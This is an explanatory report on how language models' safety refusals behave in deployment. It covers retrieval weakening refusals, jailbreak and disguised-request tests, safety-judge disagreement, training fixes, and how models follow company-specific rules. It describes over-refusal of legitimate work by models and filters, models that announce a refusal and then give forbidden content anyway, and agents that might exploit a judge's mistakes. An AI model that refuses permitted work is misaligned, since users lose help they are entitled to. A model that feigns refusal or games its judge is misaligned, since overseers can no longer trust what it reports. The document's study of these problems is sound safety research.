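The table shows that this can work well. Even with the stricter Claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1 refused only about one in 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Typical questions about company policy should lead to even fewer refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so better training can improve both at once. However, on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6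 but also refused more legitimate ones.

A score of 0% applies only to the set of questions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's refusal figures also exclude the effect of its filters, which can block a request that the model would have answered.

For some companies, the filters matter much more than the model's own refusals. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they affected under 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely by subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found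 that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these errors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. A law firm might never notice these blocks, but a drug company might be unable to use the model for some of its research unless it qualified for Anthropic's programme for vetted life-science organisations.

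## How retrieved documents weaken safety tuning

Most research on safety tuning gives the model a harmful request without the documents that a RAG system would add. In tests on older and smaller models, adding even trustworthy documents often made the answers less safe.

### The same questions with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues asked eleven models released in 2023 and 2024 their 5,592 harmful questions directly, without jailbreaks. Each model answered in three settings: without documents, with five Wikipedia paragraphs and told to use only those, and with the same paragraphs but allowed to use its own knowledge too. A keyword search selected the paragraphs from about 20 million. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, labelled the responses safe or unsafe.

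Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses with retrieved documents than without them. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it failed from seven to all 16. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

Wikipedia does contain some dangerous information, so the researchers checked how much of the increase came from there. They had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B look for paragraphs that contained an unsafe answer to the question, and counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both models flagged it. They then removed false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained an unsafe paragraph, most often about malware. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe ones, so its overall rate was

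0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

About 82% of its unsafe responses therefore came from sets labelled safe. A company that removed every document labelled unsafe would still have an unsafe response rate of about 8%. The last column of the table combines the rates for other models in the same way.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
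| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe in every setting. Zephyr hardly changed because it was already unsafe. Models that were safer without documents were mostly safer with them too, but a low rate of unsafe responses without documents didn't ensure a low rate with them. Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at 0.3%, but with documents Llama's rate was about nine times Claude's.

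These rates apply only to harmful questions. If one in 1,000 questions that employees ask is harmful, Llama-3-8B would give about 3 unsafe responses per million questions without retrieved documents and about 92 with them. Some responses counted as unsafe might also be acceptable in a particular business. For example, the unsafe categories include the unauthorised practice of law, but An and colleagues point out that answering legal questions may be fine when the corpus consists of statutes.

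### How harmless documents lead to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that models produced from safe documents and found two kinds of behaviour. In one, the model put harmless facts to a harmful use. Asked how to evade the police in a car chase, one model turned a paragraph about officers tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to get away. Another had a paragraph on why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and used it to write a speech promoting denial.

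In other cases the model added harmful information from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. It had refused to give the same information when it had no documents.

Adding a single paragraph noticeably changed a model's behaviour, and unsafe responses tended to become more frequent as the researchers added more paragraphs. Retrieving fewer documents would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

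Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, since its rate of unsafe responses fell slightly when it was given documents. To find out why, An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often stating that the paragraphs held nothing relevant. The other ten models answered 64–78% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma looked safe mainly because it was bad at finding answers, whether harmful or harmless. A company that compared models only by their unsafe responses might choose Gemma and get an assistant that often failed to answer ordinary questions about leave.

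Retrieval did help against one kind of attack. The researchers used a program to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful question, made Llama-3-8B answer it. Most of these strings stopped working when the model was also given documents. Strings tuned to a particular set of documents worked better, but adding a string to the question also changed which documents the search returned, which made the attack less reliable.

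### Separating the topic from the answer

When an ordinary search picks the documents a model sees, it is hard to tell whether the harm comes from the answer they contain, their topic or the extra text. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves. They had a model write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and tested five open-weight models on 346 of them. Each question came in four versions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening.

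The table shows how often a response contained the specific dangerous information in the reference answer. An AI judge marked the responses and agreed with two people on 95–96% of a sample of 100.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
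| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Every model gave the dangerous answer far more often when the documents contained it. The models that read harmless documents best were, if anything, less likely to give dangerous answers, even though skill at reading documents could do the most harm in this setting. With only five models, that pattern could easily be chance.

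Three safety judges separately decided by majority vote whether each response was harmful. They rated fewer responses harmful than were accurate, partly because they judged safe many descriptions of historical events and some responses that the model presented as purely educational. Every model's rate of harmful responses was highest when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to about their usual level or below it, and Phi's rose slightly from a low level.

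Qwen was the exception, becoming considerably more harmful with documents on the same topic than with no documents. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, it refused outright without documents. Given articles on related weapons, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then listed steps anyway. Given random articles, it wrote only that the information was missing. Documents on the same topic raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points, so many of its additional harmful responses probably lacked the specific answer the benchmark required.

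Random documents produced the safest responses from all five models, partly because the models were instructed to answer only from the documents. The reason given in many refusals was that the documents lacked the information. Such a refusal isn't evidence that safety tuning worked, and it doesn't show what the model would do if someone added a document with the answer.

The risk therefore depends a good deal on the corpus. If someone asks an HR assistant how to make explosives, the search will return irrelevant passages about leave and pensions, much like the random articles. A strict instruction to answer only from the handbook may make the assistant safer than the same model without documents. A chemical manufacturer's corpus is more likely to contain part of the answer, and the company may need to keep those documents for legitimate work.

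### Whether the two studies conflict

An and colleagues found that safe documents made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that documents without the answer had little effect on most of the models they tested. The results differ partly because the two teams judged whether a document was safe in different ways.

An and colleagues kept a paragraph in the safe group unless both judges flagged it, so an unsafe answer that either judge missed counted as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser were stricter and had a model check every set of documents on the same topic, rejecting any set that contained even part of the answer. Partial answers made up 42% of the cases they classed as containing the answer. A paragraph with part of a dangerous answer could therefore count as safe in the first study but as containing the answer in the second.

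The published rates allow a rough test of how much this matters. Suppose that truly safe documents have no effect, and that the unsafe documents both judges missed are as harmful as the ones they caught. The share of supposedly safe sets that were really unsafe would then have to be

(rate with safe documents − rate with none) / (rate with unsafe documents − rate with none)

For Llama-3-8B this share is (7.9 − 0.3) / (31.5 − 0.3), or about 24%. For labelling errors to explain the whole effect, the judges would have had to miss more than four-fifths of all the unsafe sets, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and considered the method effective. The same calculation gives 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama-2-7B. All the models received the same documents, so labelling errors alone should give about equal shares. Labelling errors probably account for part of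 the effect, but not all of it.

The questions also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests for specialist advice and requests to write harmful material, such as propaganda. An and colleagues included both. Harmless facts are easy to turn into a misleading speech, but a document helps answer a question about the ingredients of an explosive only if it contains them.

The two studies also tested different models, and Qwen's results fit the earlier finding. The evidence is consistent with an effect that is large in some models, small in others, and stronger for some kinds of request. A company can't tell from either study how its own model will behave.

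### How far safety judges disagree

Both studies also depend on automatic safety judges, and these often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a response. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is useful because two judges that rarely flag anything will agree on most responses even if they never flag the same one.

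Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared LlamaGuard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of all responses and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. Their kappa was 0.66, which means they agreed about 90% of the time, compared with about 72% expected by chance. These figures imply that at least one of them flagged about 22% of the responses, but both flagged only about 12%. ShieldGemma had a kappa of 0.47 or 0.48 with each of the others.

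The gaps were much larger for some subjects. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud and scams, and WildGuard flagged 16.2%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% and LlamaGuard 15.8%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which probably explains why it missed fraud. A bank that tested its assistant with ShieldGemma alone could conclude that the assistant had almost no problem with fraud.

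Judges' errors can also exaggerate the effect of retrieval. When a model refuses nearly every harmful question, the judge has few chances to make mistakes, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. With documents, the model answers more questions, and the judge may wrongly flag some harmless answers. Hypothetically, if a model gave harmless answers to half the questions and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of those answers, the measured unsafe rate would rise by 2.5 points with no increase in harm. An and colleagues found that their judge agreed with another judge 85% of the time, so errors of this size are possible.

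They probably don't explain the main results, though. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found broadly the same pattern across the four settings with each of their judges, and also when they measured accuracy, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### Agents that search for themselves

The models in those two studies received documents whether they needed them or not, whereas an agent can choose whether to search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, each without search and as an agent that could search Wikipedia or the web. Search improved answers to ordinary factual questions, but the agents refused fewer harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks for web agents. The last column shows the effect of telling the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before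 searching and to check its answer afterwards.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The margins of error are 6 to 12 points, so small differences between the columns mean little. The safety instructions clearly helped Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini but did not help Qwen or Mistral. On 250 harmless prompts, a Llama agent with web search was as safe as the model alone.

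A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harm, because an agent can respond to a harmful request with harmless information. On SafeArena, another model rated the safety of GPT-4o-mini's responses from 1 to 5. With web search, the average safety rating fell from 4.59 to 4.06, a smaller decline than the drop in its refusal rate suggests.

Yu and colleagues write that agents with search often behaved less safely than uncensored models without it, meaning models whose tendency to refuse someone had removed. Their results support this mainly for questions about social stereotypes. In the main experiment, all the agents refused harmful requests more often than their uncensored versions did. But in a later test with semantic search, which many companies use, a Llama agent refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the uncensored model and 82% for the ordinary one.

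Improving the search so that it found 50% of the relevant documents on a separate test, up from 17%, left safety about the same or slightly better. A single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety for a Llama agent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. But their agents had instructions about searching and summarising that the models without search did not have, and these may have caused part of the decline. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept the instructions the same across their three sets of documents and found that the content mattered a great deal.

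### Why retrieval has this effect

Some of the extra harm occurs because the documents supply dangerous information that the model lacks or remembers poorly, and the model passes it on. This explanation fits the large rise in accuracy when the documents contained the answer, but it can't account for the harmful answers the model gives when the documents contain nothing harmful.

Random articles did not make the models less safe, which is some evidence that context length is not the main reason retrieved documents weaken refusals. But the models were also told to use only the documents, which gave them another reason to refuse and could have hidden an effect of length. Long contexts might still weaken refusals by themselves, since much safety training uses short prompts.

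An and colleagues suspect that refusals fail because RAG changes the task. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful questions, but a RAG prompt tells it to summarise sources, so refusals may fail as they do on other unfamiliar inputs. Once the model handles the request as a summarising task, it may add information from its training to make the answer more helpful. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

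Research on related tasks supports this view. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* that assigning a model part of a research job, such as planning or writing, moved its internal state away from the pattern that normally accompanies refusal. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes older models given harmful text with an innocent-looking task. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, harmful responses fell below 5% for several of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Those models could recognise the harm but often did not check for it unless told to.

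A deployer can easily add such a check. Safety instructions had mixed results in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so the deployer should probably test the check on its own model before relying on it.

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines refusals that occur because the context contains harmful passages. For example, a safety officer who asks how to store a chemical might get no answer because the search also returned a report on a poisoning.

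### Training that reduces the effect

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tried to fix the problem through training. They first measured it in several small models. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful responses 14.3% of the time without retrieval and 51.0% of the time when the system always retrieved documents. When the model acted as an agent that could choose whether to search, the rate was 27.3%. Extra training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions raised the agent's rate to 36.3%.

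Harmful responses were most common when the agent had sent an unsafe search query, but filtering the search isn't enough by itself to prevent them. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. An agent that writes a harmful query has perhaps already begun to comply with the request, and it can still answer from memory when the search fails.

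Zhan and colleagues then trained the agent on about 79,000 factual questions mixed with about 12,000 harmful requests. For a factual question, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For a harmful request, leaving aside penalties for bad formatting and an overall scaling factor, it was

R = s + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)

Here s is −1.5 for an unsafe final answer. For a safe one, it rises with helpfulness, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for an answer that fully addresses the question. The terms v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the scores for up to three search queries, with +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one.

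Although the query scores are small, the training applies each one at the point where the agent finishes writing the query, which makes it easier for the agent to learn which queries to avoid. The trained agent gave harmful responses to 5.8% of the StrongREJECT requests without these scores and to 0.2% with them.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that produced these figures, had also scored the agent's answers during training, so the agent could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4. On 192 responses labelled by people, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 94.3% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 89.1%. Llama Guard 4, a successor to the judge in An and colleagues' study, was right 78.1% of the time. The next table gives the share of harmful responses before and after safety training, according to each judge. "Before" means the agent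 trained only on factual questions.

| Test set | Before, GPT-OSS | After, GPT-OSS | Before, Claude | After, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 2.2% | 34.5% | 7.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 40.6% | 5.9% |
| WildTeaming (jailbreaks) | 87.3% | 1.9% | 91.5% | 15.7% |

The training removed more than 90% of the harmful responses on every set when judged by GPT-OSS-20B, and 79–85% when judged by Claude, which is still a large improvement. But on the jailbreaks, the number of remaining harmful responses was about eight times as high with Claude as the judge. A provider that trains and tests a model with the same judge may therefore make the model look safer than it is.

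After the training, the agent answered factual questions about as well as before, but it refused more harmless requests. It refused 12.1% of 300 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5.4% for the original agent and 1.0% for the agent trained only on factual questions. Some of those refusals still offered useful help. Part of the safety gain came from searching less, since the agent searched on 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6%.

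The method worked less well on a model with 3 billion parameters than on one with 7 billion. After training, the smaller agent still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the jailbreaks, even when scored by the more lenient judge.

In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the rest of the agent's work. A harmful request can break down into searches that each look innocent, so scoring only the queries may miss it. Their method finds the step where an agent first goes wrong and trains the agent to prefer a safer action there, using only 2,000 harmful prompts. They also found that external filters on queries and documents helped only partly.

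### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The most capable systems they tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from 2025. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Operator refused 79% of the harmful prompts, while a model without tools refused 97%. Operator had many tools besides search, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

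Larger models tended to lose less of their safety. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma with and without Wikipedia.

| Gemma model | SafeArena refusals, no search | SafeArena refusals, Wikipedia | XSTest refusals, no search | XSTest refusals, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 82% | 24% | 99% | 68% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 59% | 99% | 78% |
| 12 billion | 92% | 57% | 99% | 87% |
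| 27 billion | 91% | 70% | 100% | 94% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained at every model size, but it narrowed as models got larger, from 58 to 21 points on SafeArena and from 31 to 6 on XSTest, a set of plainly worded unsafe prompts. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a Qwen agent with 14 billion parameters was no more harmful on StrongREJECT than the same model without search, although always retrieving documents still roughly doubled its rate of harmful responses. Size isn't the only factor, since GPT-4o did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in An and colleagues' study.

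Current frontier models are much larger and better trained, so the effect is probably smaller in them, but these studies can't show how small. Standing instructions strongly affect Claude Fable 5.1, so the rest of the context can evidently still matter, which is a reason not to assume that the effect of retrieved documents has disappeared.

A deployer can measure the effect by asking its assistant the same harmful questions with retrieval on and off, and having people check a sample of the judge's labels. It should get the provider's permission first. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their study to avoid being banned, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

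## An organisation's own rules and its own fine-tuning

Providers train models to refuse requests that involve the harms on their own lists. A bank may also forbid its assistant to give customers tailored investment advice, and a pharmacy may forbid its assistant to suggest changes to a dose. Even when a provider's list covers the same subject, its rule can differ from the organisation's. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, allows financial advice with a disclaimer. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such advice may not satisfy the rules for a broker or an investment firm.

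A company can add its own rules through a filter, through the model's standing instructions or through further training.

### What general-purpose filters miss

Gehrmann and colleagues, who work at Bloomberg, listed content risks for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some categories, such as offensive language and personal data, also appear on general lists. Others are specific to finance, such as recommending a share or a broker, passing on non-public information, and suggesting a trade that would manipulate a price. A separate category covers answering questions unrelated to finance.

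They then tested four open filters on this list. In four exercises, people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering tried to make financial question-answering systems break the rules. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 questions and 772 of the 7,340 responses unsafe. Each filter ran once with its developer's instructions and once with the financial risks added to those instructions. The false alarms in the table come from a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions.

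| Filter | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, financial risks added | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, financial risks added | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, financial risks added | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, financial risks added | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

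With the developers' instructions, even the best filter missed 78% of the unsafe questions. Only ShieldGemma improved much when the financial risks were added to the instructions. It then caught 73% of the questions seeking financial recommendations, up from 0%, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary business questions. Almost every other setup failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market.

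The totals somewhat understate the filters' performance, because more than a quarter of the unsafe questions were attempts at prompt injection or jailbreaking, for which Meta offers a separate filter. But the filters also did badly on subjects they were designed for. With their developers' instructions, they caught only 23–46% of the questions in a category that covers violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm. All four filters were released before 2025.

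Some newer filters read a company's written rules each time they check a conversation. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in this role, using 1,000 conversations and policies of about 20 rules each. Each model had to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that no model could have seen in training.

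Getting the whole list right is a strict test. A filter that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole list right only 54% of the time. A bank that just wants to block bad answers needs to know only whether an answer broke any rule. The drop caused by exceptions is more worrying, because real policies contain many of them.

### Rules in the instructions

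Writing a company's rules into the standing instructions is simpler than adding a filter, but the provider hasn't trained the model on those rules. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models follow written policies, describes rules that require outright refusal as the ones frontier models follow most reliably. Nearly all the refusal rules it set aside came from the providers' own specifications.

For *Compass*, which is unrelated to the agent-training method of the same name, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a financial firm, a healthcare provider and a carmaker. They listed what each organisation's assistant may do and what it must not do. The healthcare assistant, for example, may give clinic locations but must not diagnose or adjust doses. They then wrote 5,920 requests of four kinds. These include allowed requests that look forbidden, such as one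 from a person who needs the emergency unit's phone number because a colleague has collapsed with chest pain, and forbidden requests disguised, for instance, as hypothetical stories. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

| Model | Allowed, plain | Allowed, looks forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
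| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 92.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 90.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.6% | 79.7% | 37.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.3% | 82.6% | 39.6% | 18.6% |

Every model handled straightforward allowed requests well, but none correctly declined more than 40% of the plainly forbidden ones. In the healthcare scenario, GPT-5 correctly declined one of 60. Giving the models retrieved documents made little difference on allowed requests and brought only small, inconsistent gains on forbidden ones.

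The test setup may make the models look worse than they are. A model passed a test of a forbidden request only if it declined the request and broke no rule, so a reply that steered the customer to a permitted subject without declining could fail. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. But many of the failures were real. In 61–65% of the closed models' failures on disguised requests, the model stated a refusal and then gave the forbidden content anyway. A company that measures compliance by searching its logs for refusals would count those responses as successes.

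### Staying on the subject

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler rule, that an assistant should answer only questions within its job. They set up 21 assistants, including one for HR and one for a bank. Each assistant's instructions listed what it was and wasn't allowed to do, with examples, and gave a standard reply for everything else. The off-topic questions came from school and university exams. The test also included disguised versions, which another model had reworded to look like part of the job.

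| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

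GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions here but correctly declined only 13% of the plainly forbidden requests in the study by Choi and colleagues. The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap. A chemistry question is obviously outside an HR assistant's job, whereas a question about a dose is close to a healthcare assistant's usual work. Pharmacy customers are also much more likely to ask about doses than about chemistry exams, so a good score for staying on topic is weak evidence that a model will follow the rules that matter most to the pharmacy.

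Models were more likely to answer off-topic questions after they had answered one. Lei and colleagues took a disguised off-topic question that an HR assistant had answered and followed it with more off-topic questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

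### When several rules apply at once

When a customer with diabetes asks a restaurant's assistant about lunch, the assistant may have to follow two rules at once, describing the dishes but giving no personal medical advice. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, looked at 1,000 exchanges from chatbots in real use and found that 47.6% involved more than one rule. Errors were about three times as common in those exchanges as in the others.

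They then built 900 requests for 30 invented companies, each specifying what the response must contain and what it must leave out. When tested on one rule at a time, five models made errors in only 2.4–4.2% of cases. When the same rules applied together, the error rates of nine models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27.0%. Models had particular trouble with rules that require a step first, such as checking a customer's identity before discussing an account. In tests designed to get a model to answer before the required step, 55% of responses were wrong.

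The single-rule results are far better than those of Choi and colleagues. The models were newer, the single-rule tests included permissions as well as bans, and a response could pass without an explicit refusal if it left out the forbidden content. The two studies therefore agree more on how easily a simple test can miss rule-breaking than on how often models break rules.

Liu and colleagues chose combinations of rules that were likely to cause trouble, so the error rates for combined rules don't estimate errors in everyday use. When they had a model write tests from the policies without this selection, the error rate was 4.0%. However, their AI judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people found and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the good responses. If the judge erred at those rates throughout, the nine-model average of 33.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 44%. GPT-5.5 also wrote the requests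 and a Gemini model judged the responses, which may have helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the two best scores.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test on three city chatbots already open to the public, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. They gave each chatbot 30 requests based on published policies and judged 44 of the 90 responses wrong.

### Making the rules hold better

Choi and colleagues tried three remedies. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

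| Setup | Allowed, plain | Allowed, looks forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| Stronger instruction to refuse | 99.0% | 92.3% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| Eight worked examples | 98.1% | 87.2% | 28.0% | 33.9% |
| Separate filter on requests | 93.3% | 36.9% | 96.5% | 60.6% |

The filter, a small model given the same rules, worked far better than the changes to the instructions, but it blocked most of the allowed requests that looked forbidden. Its value depends on what people ask. If 990 of every 1,000 requests were plainly allowed and 10 were plainly forbidden, the filter would stop about seven more forbidden requests and spoil about 46 more allowed ones. A pharmacy might accept that trade-off for questions about doses, but a carmaker that only wants to avoid mentioning competitors probably would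 not.

Lei and colleagues saw much larger effects when they followed the user's question with a reminder to go back to the standing instructions. The reminder raised Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate for disguised off-topic questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of in-scope questions. But it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. A deployer therefore needs to test such a reminder on each model it uses.

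When a rule describes a procedure, software can track the steps. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned customer-service policies into flow charts and used a second model to give the assistant the next step. The share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 assistant completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%.

### Training the model on the rules

A company can also fine-tune a model by training it further on the company's own examples, which can make it follow company rules better. Choi and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, on seven of their eight organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. Correct responses to disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to 60–62%, with little loss on allowed ones. The models had apparently learned something general about following such rules.

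Li, Li and Que (2026), in *DUET*, aimed the training at the words where a rule makes a difference. Two identical copies of a teacher model read the response that a student model is writing, but only one copy sees the rule. At each token, the method measures how far the two copies disagree about what should come next:

d = ½ × [KL(p⁺ ‖ p⁻) + KL(p⁻ ‖ p⁺)]

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the next-token probabilities with and without the rule, and KL is the divergence used in safety tuning. The copies differ only in whether they are given the rule, so any difference in their predictions comes from the rule. The method keeps the 10% of tokens with the largest d, along with their close neighbours. At those tokens, it trains the student towards the copy given the rule and away from the other. Training on ordinary questions as well keeps the student from refusing everything.

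After training on about 2,500 examples, Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters still broke the company's rules in 15–28% of the requests designed to make them do so, and they stayed useful on 88–93% of ordinary requests. A third of the requests designed to break rules involved rules from outside the training set. The company can change the rules without retraining because they are in the model's instructions.

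### How fine-tuning can undo refusals

Most companies fine-tune for other reasons, such as a consistent style or better performance on a specialised task. Standard fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the model's parameters θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the instructions, the user's message and the desired answer in example i. The formula rewards the model only for making the desired answers more likely. If the examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in it protects the refusals that the provider trained in.

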